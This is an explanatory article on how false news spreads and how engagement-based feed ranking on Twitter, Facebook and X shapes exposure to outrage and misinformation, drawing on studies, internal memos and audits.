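Bots could have caused the gap between true and false rumours, so the researchers used a detection program that scored every account from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled a bot, based on more than 1,000 features such as the timing of its tweets. They removed accounts that scored 0.5 or more, about 13% of the total, before their main analysis. When they put the bots back in, true and false cascades grew by a similar proportion. They concluded that human behaviour accounts for most of the gap.

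They also tried lower thresholds, which removed more accounts. The table gives the share of cascades that got at least one retweet, calculated from the counts in their supplement.

| Bot score at which an account was removed | Accounts removed | False cascades with a retweet | True cascades with a retweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0% | 48% | 32% |
| 0.5 (main analysis) | 13% | 39% | 25% |
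| 0.4 | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 26% | 19% |

False cascades stay ahead at every threshold, but their lead falls from 16 percentage points to about 6. This suggests that accounts with somewhat bot-like habits, such as people who retweet constantly, contributed a good part of the original lead. It doesn't show that bots caused the roughly 10 points that disappeared, because a threshold that removes half of all accounts must be removing many humans.

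### The same size, the same shape

The paper's most quoted line is that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than the truth. Some of these differences overlap, because a cascade that involves more people will usually be deeper and broader too. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, returned to the same Twitter data and matched true and false cascades by size, so that a true cascade of 100 people, for example, had a false counterpart of the same size. The differences in depth and breadth almost entirely disappeared.

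Epidemic models help explain this. In simple models, a more infectious virus causes larger outbreaks, but outbreaks of the same size look alike. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul, Strogatz and Ugander explain why. An outbreak of four people always takes three infections after the first case. Higher infectiousness makes those infections more likely but doesn't affect who infects whom.

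On this account, false rumours follow much the same paths as true ones, and people are simply more likely to pass them on. The 2018 study's main finding, that false cascades were larger, therefore still holds, and size is the measure that doesn't depend on guessing who retweeted whom. But the study no longer supports the idea that false rumours spread in a distinctive pattern, such as unusually long chains from person to person. When Juul and Ugander applied the same method to petitions, videos, pictures and news, the differences in shape remained, so the method can detect such differences when they exist.

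According to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argued from the reanalysis that warnings on stories that had passed through long chains would slow true and false news equally. Ugander preferred measures that make people less willing to share false stories specifically, and pointed to experiments in which asking people to think about accuracy reduced their sharing of false news but not of true news. It remained unclear why false stories are more infectious. Matching cascades by size can't identify the reason, because novelty, anger and party loyalty would all make cascades larger.

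### Different samples, different winners

Poynter (2018) complained that most press coverage had presented a study of fact-checked claims as a comparison of truth and falsehood in general. Fact-checkers work mainly on claims that somebody doubts. If nobody disputes that an earthquake struck, no fact-checker issues a verdict, however many people retweet the news. The study's 490 true rumours are therefore a poor guide to true news as a whole.

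To address part of this objection, Vosoughi and colleagues used software to find 169 further rumours that the six organisations had not checked, and had three students investigate them. False rumours again had larger cascades than true ones, so the result didn't depend on the fact-checkers' choices. But the software searched for rumours, so it would also have missed most undisputed news.

When users rather than professionals choose what to check, the result can reverse. In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022) studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had written notes on in Birdwatch, the pilot of what is now X's Community Notes. The volunteers judged 94% of these tweets misleading. After adjusting for the author's followers and several other features, Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that tweets judged misleading got about 37% fewer retweets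 than the others. Very few users could see the notes during the pilot, so the notes can't have reduced retweets much.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs suggest that the explanation is partly which tweets people choose to check. Birdwatch volunteers tended to pick tweets from accounts with many followers, while professional fact-checkers tended to pick claims from less influential ones. The 872 tweets that volunteers judged not misleading are probably unusual as well, because few people would vouch for a tweet unless it was already prominent or under attack.

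Earlier evidence was mixed too. In a study by Friggeri and colleagues of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, true rumours got more shares each than false ones, and depth hardly differed. Vosoughi and colleagues discount this study partly because it was smaller than theirs and did not cover the rise of false news after 2013.

Some later work agrees with the Twitter result. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) covers the mass protests in Chile and the COVID-19 pandemic. On Twitter, false content took two hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took six. True and false cascades differed significantly in size, but the differences in depth and breadth fell just short of significance. This is roughly what one would expect from Juul and Ugander's analysis. However, the cascades consist of replies, so some of the speed may come from people arguing with the false claims.

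Together, these studies support the claim that, among disputed claims that professionals or researchers select for checking, the false ones often spread further. They don't support the same claim about everything people post, so the finding is narrower than the one in the headlines.

### Novelty against belief and outrage

The two experiments in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* tried to vary novelty by using information that participants either had or had not seen before. This made no difference to what they were willing to share. But participants did not rate the unseen information as more novel, so the experiments did not fairly test the novelty explanation. They do show that it is risky to assume, as the 2018 study had to, that people notice the novelty a researcher measures.

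In these experiments, surprise explained sharing less well than novelty did. Participants were most willing to share information that fitted what they already believed, which was also the information that surprised them least. This counts against any theory that people share things mainly because they are surprising.

Believability also seems to help tweets spread. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) found that, among misleading tweets that volunteers had checked, those that were easy to believe spread more and those that people perceived as harmful spread less. This counts against the idea that the strangest stories spread most, but it doesn't rule out surprise in Itti and Baldi's sense as an explanation, because a claim that nobody believes can't produce that kind of surprise.

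Outrage is the best-supported alternative to novelty. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. Across more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, links to unreliable sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares, whether or not the source was reliable. Anger was also associated with more sharing by people who had not opened the link.

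In one of their experiments, 730 Americans said how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. The researchers had chosen true and false headlines that provoked either much outrage or little. Participants were more willing to share the outrageous ones, and whether a headline was true made no significant difference. If people on Twitter behave the same way, false stories could get more retweets because they are more often outrageous, even if nobody cares how new they are. The disgust in replies to false rumours in the 2018 study would also fit this explanation.

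McLoughlin and colleagues didn't measure novelty, so they can't say whether novelty or outrage matters more. Their outrageous headlines may also have been more surprising than the others. Still, outrage was associated with a greater willingness to share in an experiment, and there is no comparable evidence for novelty.

Altay and colleagues' participants were on balance more willing to share true headlines than false ones, which differs from the pattern on Twitter. One possible reason is that participants were shown a fixed list of headlines. On Twitter, people who invent stories can keep trying until one catches on, without having to wait for real events to report.

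The right remedy depends on why people share a story. Accuracy reminders are based on the assumption that people want to share accurate information but have been careless. McLoughlin and colleagues expect these reminders to be less effective against outrageous stories, because someone who shares one to show loyalty or condemn a wrong may not care much whether it is true.

### Retweets and ranking

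Twitter made a ranked timeline the default only in 2016, so users had a reverse-chronological feed for most of the period that the 2018 study covers. False rumours could therefore gain their lead without a program that promoted engaging posts, although the study is often cited as evidence about algorithms. PsyPost's *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* describes later evidence that supports the same conclusion, from a comparison of several platforms, including Mastodon, whose home feed is chronological.

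Ranking algorithms could still widen or narrow the gap. According to a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center of McLoughlin and colleagues' work, *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), algorithms may promote an article that provokes outrage even when users are angry because it is false. An algorithm that also used fact-checkers' ratings could rank the same article lower.

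Measuring the contribution of ranking requires running the same posts under different rules. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) does this for X in simulations. For each scoring rule, the researchers calculate how much larger the cascades of low-credibility tweets are, on average, than those of high-credibility tweets, then subtract the gap under a simple additive rule. If low-credibility cascades averaged 300 more users under one rule and 200 more under the additive rule, the first rule would have added 100 users to the gap. Vosoughi and colleagues could not make this comparison because each of their cascades happened only once, in whatever feed Twitter was showing at the time.

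## Facebook's 2018 change to favour comments and shares

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it was changing its News Feed ranking to favour posts that led to *meaningful social interactions* (MSI), especially among friends and family. By the end of that year, some of its researchers were asking whether the feed rewarded outrage. Many of the company's internal memos about the results of the change later became public.

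Many of the memos come from Frances Haugen, a former employee whose lawyers gave them to US authorities in 2021. Some of the writers worked on teams whose job was to find harms, so the collection probably contains more criticism than a random sample of Facebook's internal documents would.

### A friendlier feed and fewer comments

Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, said the aim was to connect people with each other more and have them consume less media alone (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

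The company also had a less public motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff never worked out exactly why, but feared users might eventually leave. More comments would therefore serve both aims, provided comments were a good sign of meaningful contact.

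Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each action. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Analysts also studied experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to predict how much more the people who wrote them would post. A comment's weight therefore partly reflected how much it was expected to encourage the recipient to post again.

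In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. Metz reports that replying to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

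Facebook used these points as weights in the kind of scoring sum described earlier, and to measure whether the change was working. A comment could count as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols, so both "You should all be ashamed" and "So happy for you both" could qualify. Such a comment earned 9 points even if it came from a stranger. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the surveys didn't seem to have asked about the content of posts or comments.

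When a newspaper or politician posted on a public page, a user's own like did not add to the post's score, but the score rose if the user reshared the post and friends then reacted, commented or reshared it again. Facebook called this "downstream MSI" and tried to predict it for each post. A report on bus fares might therefore score much higher if a reader reshared it with an angry comment than if the reader appreciated it and closed it.

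### The price of an angry face

Facebook introduced the emoji reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" in 2016, before the 2018 change, and from 2017 its ranking treated each as worth five likes. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) used internal documents to trace the later weights.

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
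| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes for "love" and "sad" |

An employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on false, toxic and low-quality posts about politics and health. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the ranking would then show them more posts like it.

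The angry face made up a small part of the total. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, according to a 2020 document, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, those clicks would have added about 2 billion points, against 63 billion from likes. They could matter a lot on the posts where they were concentrated, but the 30 points for a comment may have done more to favour quarrels than the angry face, which got most of the attention.

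### What publishers and parties told Facebook

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official in the autumn of 2018 that the most divisive posts were going viral. He cited BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti said that staff felt pressure to make bad content or do poorly.

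BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain. Its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and traffic to Topix, the site whose comments Chen and Berger had counted, fell by 53%. But Facebook's researchers followed up the complaint in November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. They found the same pattern when they looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains. This is a correlation, and it concerns clicks, but the evidence is independent of Peretti's own claims.

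Political parties gave similar accounts. In a Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India told Facebook much the same.

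The Polish figure is the party's own estimate, and a party whose posts have turned nasty has a reason to blame an algorithm. A measurement from outside Facebook is also inconclusive. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which gave people other reasons to be angry. The parties' accounts are most useful as evidence about incentives. If they are accurate, the feed changed what politicians wrote as well as which of their posts people saw.

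Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found a rise in articles on divisive subjects such as abortion, religion and guns after the change, with "angry" the dominant reaction on many pages. In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. The change also had benefits, since material shared by close connections was more trustworthy and users found it more meaningful. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the effects of favouring reshares and comments outweighed those benefits.

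By Facebook's own measures, the change worked for a while, slowing the decline in comments and mostly raising the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note showing that people spent more time looking at the feed through 2018. In India, the new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), reduced daily use on Android phones. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

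### Fixes, refusals and Facebook's reply

Staff had raised the problem of divisive content before. According to The Wall Street Journal (2020), senior executives had largely shelved earlier research, and the policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". After 2018, proposals focused on how sharing worked, so Facebook did not have to judge individual posts.

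One proposal was to reduce the influence of downstream MSI. Early tests showed that doing so for political and health posts reduced the spread of falsehoods, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it lowered MSI much. He was putting a metric that Facebook had adopted as a sign of users' well-being ahead of a change meant to reduce harm.

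Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a month-long test for countries at risk of violence. One group's feeds would slow posts that were spreading quickly through a chain of reshares. Another group's would demote posts that had already passed through at least two reshares, and a third group's would stop using downstream meaningful social interactions (MSI) to rank any content. A control group would keep the ordinary ranking. Staff wanted to know which change best reduced inflammatory posts and misinformation, and how much each lowered MSI and visits. They had already demoted long reshare chains in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where they considered the measure effective.

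Until 2019, nobody noticed a flaw in how Facebook demoted posts it judged harmful. It could halve a post's score, which was enough to push down an ordinary post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even with their scores halved.

Removing the angry reaction from the formula is the clearest success in the documents. Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook didn't change. A proposal to treat the emotions differently had been circulating since July 2019, more than a year before the company made this change.

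In response to the reporting, Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which research had traced back decades before social media. That is fair, but staff had written in the memos about the incentives the feed gave to publishers and parties, and had not blamed the change for those divisions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to their point when he said that people will exploit any such optimisation, so the company has a team to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told Metz that the change was not a "sea change", because Facebook already counted likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests before the launch.

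In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Meta partly reversed this policy in January 2025, when it said it would treat political posts from accounts a user follows more like other posts and rank them by signals including likes and views. It has not published the current feed's weights, so outsiders can't tell how heavily a comment counts relative to a like in 2026.

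### Regret and spillover

Kleinberg and colleagues' model of users with an impulsive and a reflective side offers one explanation of how a well-meant metric can fail. Facebook seems to have seen part of the problem in 2018, when Mosseri said that the company was slightly overvaluing time spent, the signal that misleads the platform in the model. But the change favoured comments and shares instead, and people also comment on impulse. Someone who has spent an hour arguing with a relative about immigration may wish that the post had never appeared.

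*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models users who enjoy what they read and share, and don't regret it. The outcome is still bad because their reading and sharing affect everyone else's feed.

In the model, people want to know a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Users' opinions and news items' positions on it are both spread around the truth in a bell curve, so most are roughly right and a few are far off on either side.

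Before clicking, a user can tell which side an item is on but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer their own side, and all users are more likely to click on items near the top. After reading an item, a user may *highlight* it, which stands for liking or sharing. Users highlight an item only if it is close to their own opinion, and those with more extreme opinions are more likely to do so. In the simplest version of the formula, a user whose opinion is exactly in the centre never highlights anything. Of the items they read that are close enough to their own opinion, a user one standard deviation from the centre highlights 39%, and a user two standard deviations away highlights 86%.

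The platform then updates each item's popularity. A click adds 1 and a highlight adds a further η (eta), the weight that the platform has chosen:

**popularity = clicks + η × highlights**

The most popular items go to the top for the next user. In a hypothetical example, a moderate article and a partisan one each get 100 clicks, but 5 readers highlight the moderate article and 20 highlight the partisan one. If highlights count for nothing (η = 0), the articles tie at 100. If each highlight counts as much as 5 clicks (η = 5), the partisan article leads by 200 to 125, and at η = 30 it leads by 700 to 250. It then moves up the page, where it gets more clicks, and some of those readers highlight it too, which raises its score further.

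Germano and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a higher η raises engagement, misinformation and polarisation together. Engagement rises because the top items are now those that readers tend to highlight. Misinformation, the average distance between the truth and what people click on, rises because most highlights come from people away from the centre. Polarisation, the gap between what the two sides click on, rises for the same reason. In a simulation with a fixed supply of articles and no one trying to mislead readers, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8.

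The result depends on who does the highlighting. If people of all opinions are equally likely to highlight, a higher η favours items near the centre, where most users are, and reduces both misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the two ends of the political spectrum accounted for a disproportionate number of shares of political and other serious news, but not of sport, entertainment and travel stories. Giving shares a heavy weight might therefore work well for restaurant tips but badly for elections.

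The model also puts the truth in the middle of public opinion, so extreme items are inaccurate by definition. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth lies far from the point that divides the two sides. When most people are wrong about a question, the minority who share most eagerly could be right.

The two models suggest different remedies. Asking users what they would like to see on reflection should help with posts they regret, but a committed partisan may still want to share the article after thinking it over. For that case, Germano and colleagues propose taxing the platform for each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable.

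### Opinions before and after

To test the model, Germano and colleagues compared opinion surveys from before and after January 2018, using 26,558 interviews conducted in Italy between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves on the left, the right or the extremes rather than nearer the centre. Afterwards, this share rose 4.6 percentage points among people who used the internet to form political opinions, relative to people who didn't. Hostility between supporters of different parties also grew by about 0.12 standard deviations in the same comparison. That figure comes from the paper's tables, and the much larger 0.9 in its text appears to be a mistake.

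The Italian survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the researchers relied on internet use as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the shift towards the extremes became statistically significant only in the third month after Facebook's change. The result holds when the researchers leave out January to March, but that doesn't rule out later effects of the election.

American surveys by the Pew Research Center did ask about Facebook. Among 11,234 respondents, Facebook users became about 7 points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other platforms. In one version of the analysis, the estimate falls to 4.4 points and is only weakly significant. The data come from six surveys spread irregularly over three and a half years. Both countries' results fit the model, but none of the surveys recorded what people saw in their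 feeds.

### A chronological feed in the 2020 election

A randomised experiment can establish cause more firmly. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, while others kept the ranked feed. If ranking for engagement simply promoted bad content, the chronological feed should have been better in every respect.

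Guess and colleagues found that users of the chronological feed saw more political content on both platforms, in addition to more untrustworthy material. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, fewer slurs, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not detectably change.

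Ranking can therefore increase some kinds of "harmful content" while reducing others. The pattern for incivility is what one would expect from the staff memos. The pattern for untrustworthy sources may reflect the ranked feed's quality measures, which Cunningham and colleagues pointed to. Chronological feeds also show more from accounts that post often, and some political pages post all day.

The experiment also did not test the 2018 formula, because by autumn 2020 Facebook had removed downstream MSI from the ranking of political and health posts and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. A companion experiment came closer to testing the staff's complaint by removing all reshares from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for the same three months. They clicked on partisan news less often, spent less time on Facebook and saw more from moderate sources, but again their opinions did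 not change detectably.

Guess told Princeton University (2023) that ranking substantially shapes what people encounter, but that the team had found limited evidence of effects on attitudes and behaviour elsewhere. The surveys in Italy and the United States seem to conflict with this. Germano and colleagues suggest that three months may be too short for opinions to shift, and that a change affecting everyone could have effects that a change for a few volunteers can't. For example, if the Polish party wrote angrier posts for Facebook's ranked feed, a volunteer with a chronological feed would still receive them, only in a different order. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports a similar caution from the research team that the findings don't rule out a polarising effect of social media in the past.

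### The emergency settings

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election, while the experiment was running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes affected the control group. Bagchi and colleagues showed that the changes had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, and argued that readers could wrongly conclude that the usual algorithm protects people from it.

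*Science*, which had published the experiment, printed the criticism with an editorial, and the researchers responded in a letter. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. The omission was more awkward because of Meta's part in the study. The company had funded it and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though it had no right to approve the results before publication, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works.

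The criticism does not undermine the random assignment. The two groups did see different feeds, and the chronological feed contained more content from untrustworthy sources. But part of that gap may be due to emergency settings that Facebook used for a few weeks, so its size is a poor guide to an ordinary month. The criticism is less relevant to the drop in incivility, since the emergency settings targeted claims about voter fraud.

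Facebook's response to the Capitol riot on 6 January 2021 also strengthens the evidence that it could reduce misinformation through ranking when it chose to. The company had already undone some of its safety measures by then, and it hurriedly restored them. One of them cut the maximum weight of a live video from 600 times the normal value to 60.

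## X's "For You" feed and the weight of angry replies

Critics of the 2020 election experiment objected partly to Meta's role in it. Three later studies examined the ranked "For You" feed on X, called Twitter until July 2023, without the company's cooperation. Many participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can record the posts a website would show them. All three compared the ranked feed with posts from the accounts each participant followed, but to answer different questions.

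### Ten tweets from each feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online marketplace for paid tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed, covering the page as it did so to keep them from reading the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They left out advertisements.

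Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty per person, in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was and said how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was about a political or social issue, they also placed it between far left and far right, and said whether its author expressed hostility towards the other political side and whether they now felt better or worse about each side. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like the ones they rated.

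Each participant rated both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. The table gives the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| Rating | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
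| Distance from the political centre | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The ranking therefore raised both shares by about a fifth, but the accounts people had chosen to follow were already fairly hostile.

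Readers' own politics could have biased their judgement of an author's tone, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets. Its labels gave similar results.

Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less upset, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

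The comparison is good evidence that Twitter's ranking showed users more divisive content than their choice of accounts would have. Nobody rated how new or surprising the tweets were, so the audit doesn't support a similar claim about novelty. It also doesn't show which part of the ranking was responsible, because in April 2023 the formula combined ten predicted actions, and the ranked feed included tweets from accounts users didn't follow, which the chronological feed left out.

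### What users asked to see

Twitter's own experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. If time spent reveals preference, they liked the ranked feed better. But when Milli and colleagues asked users, they preferred the ranked feed's tweets only slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The ranking presumably did better with sport, hobbies and jokes.

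The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile, and they left readers happier.

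But the new feed was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Users still accepted attacks on the other side, which were about as common as in Twitter's ranked feed. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers. Twitter's ranking, if anything, weakened them slightly, since 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Some of those extra tweets may have appeared because they annoyed people.

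The answers also reduce the concern that people state whatever preferences make them look good. Respondents trying to look good would probably have rejected insults aimed at either side.

As a possible remedy, Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties between tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other side. Ties were common because there were only three possible scores for twenty tweets. Breaking them this way greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the user's own side. It also made the feed no worse by users' own ratings, because a tie-break only chooses between tweets they wanted equally.

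These results come from a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. The researchers contrast their result with a Facebook study that defined groups by race or religion instead of party. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. So the echo-chamber effect of ranking by stated preference may be particular to politics.

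Asking about every post is impractical, but a platform could ask people once what they value. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set sliders for 19 values, then sorted posts by how strongly they expressed the chosen ones. This ranking and the engagement-based one agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Users could recognise the feed that matched their settings 73% of the time when they had set one value, but only 62% when they had set several.

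### Values in the feed

Some of the same researchers used these 19 values to study X's own ranking in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). The values come from Shalom Schwartz's widely used psychological theory and include caring, tradition, preserving nature and obeying rules. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and asked how much each value mattered to them. They then used a language model trained on human ratings to classify posts by the values they expressed.

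The study covered only posts from accounts the participants followed. This excluded strangers' tweets, which could have caused some of the difference between the feeds in the Milli audit. For each value, the researchers estimated whether expressing it made a post more or less likely to appear in the ranked feed.

The ranking increased exposure most for posts about obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition, and reduced it for posts about caring for others, being dependable, showing concern for all people and protecting nature.

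Epstein and colleagues compared this with what users valued using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. If a user ranks four values as caring, nature, security, tradition, and the feed promotes them in the order security, tradition, nature, caring, the correlation is −0.8. A correlation near zero would mean the feed's order was unrelated to the user's.

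The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own (−0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans). In a second study, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.037, for Republicans. The gap between the parties therefore seems reliable, but it is less clear that the feed works against Republicans' values.

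Participants had a more favorable view of the feed. In both parties, the values they thought it promoted correlated positively with their own, though only barely among Democrats.

An average of −0.15 is a weak relationship, and it concerns values rather than hostility. A post about a village parade and a post calling for mass deportations might both express tradition or security. The study didn't count angry posts, though some news coverage described the finding as "ragebait", a word for posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. It also didn't measure novelty or whether people disagreed about a post. It supports only the narrower claim that the ranking moved the feed away from the values users had stated and reflected in their choice of accounts.

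### Why a few replies could matter

If people follow accounts that suit them, something else must make the ranking diverge from their values. Epstein and colleagues collected participants' X feeds, then looked at what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The table shows how well the posts participants acted on matched their values, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
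|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values. Their replies were different, and Democrats on average replied to posts that clashed slightly with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions, but the ranking formula can give them far more influence than that share suggests.

The 2023 setting made a reply worth 27 likes. If 100 actions consist of 7 replies and 93 likes, the replies contribute 189 points and the likes 93, so replies account for two-thirds of the total. This is only a rough guide, because the real formula applies its weights to predicted actions, but it shows how something a user rarely does could strongly influence their feed. For example, a Democrat who likes ten posts about national parks and replies to one politician with a demand to resign might see more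 of that politician.

The 2023 weights also favoured back-and-forth arguments. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a website about Twitter's published code, an ordinary reply was worth 13.5 points, but a reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 75. Authors could therefore raise a post's score substantially by answering critics. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that the formula also put a high weight on negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet".

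The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. It rests on 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of those actions, which would be about 65 replies, divided between the parties. The study is also observational, so it didn't test whether users' feeds would improve if replies had a different weight or if a group of users stopped replying. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally and with more data.

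Articles for the general public have been less careful. In an article that Stuff republished, several of the same researchers call the heavy weight on replies the "smoking gun". Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the actions, were more likely on content they agreed with.

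The gap between the parties may also have a simpler explanation. If X promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone, the feed would clash more with Democrats' values even if no Democrat ever replied to anything. The researchers found that the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a ranking that favours popular posts could produce such a gap. Both explanations can be true, and separating them would take an experiment.

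### Bier's account and the published code

X didn't answer a request for comment on the study for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, replied publicly in August 2026. Bier confirmed that the feed had favoured replies and said that the program predicting them had been the largest cause of ragebait. X knew that angry replies led to more ragebait. Bier said that in July the company had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

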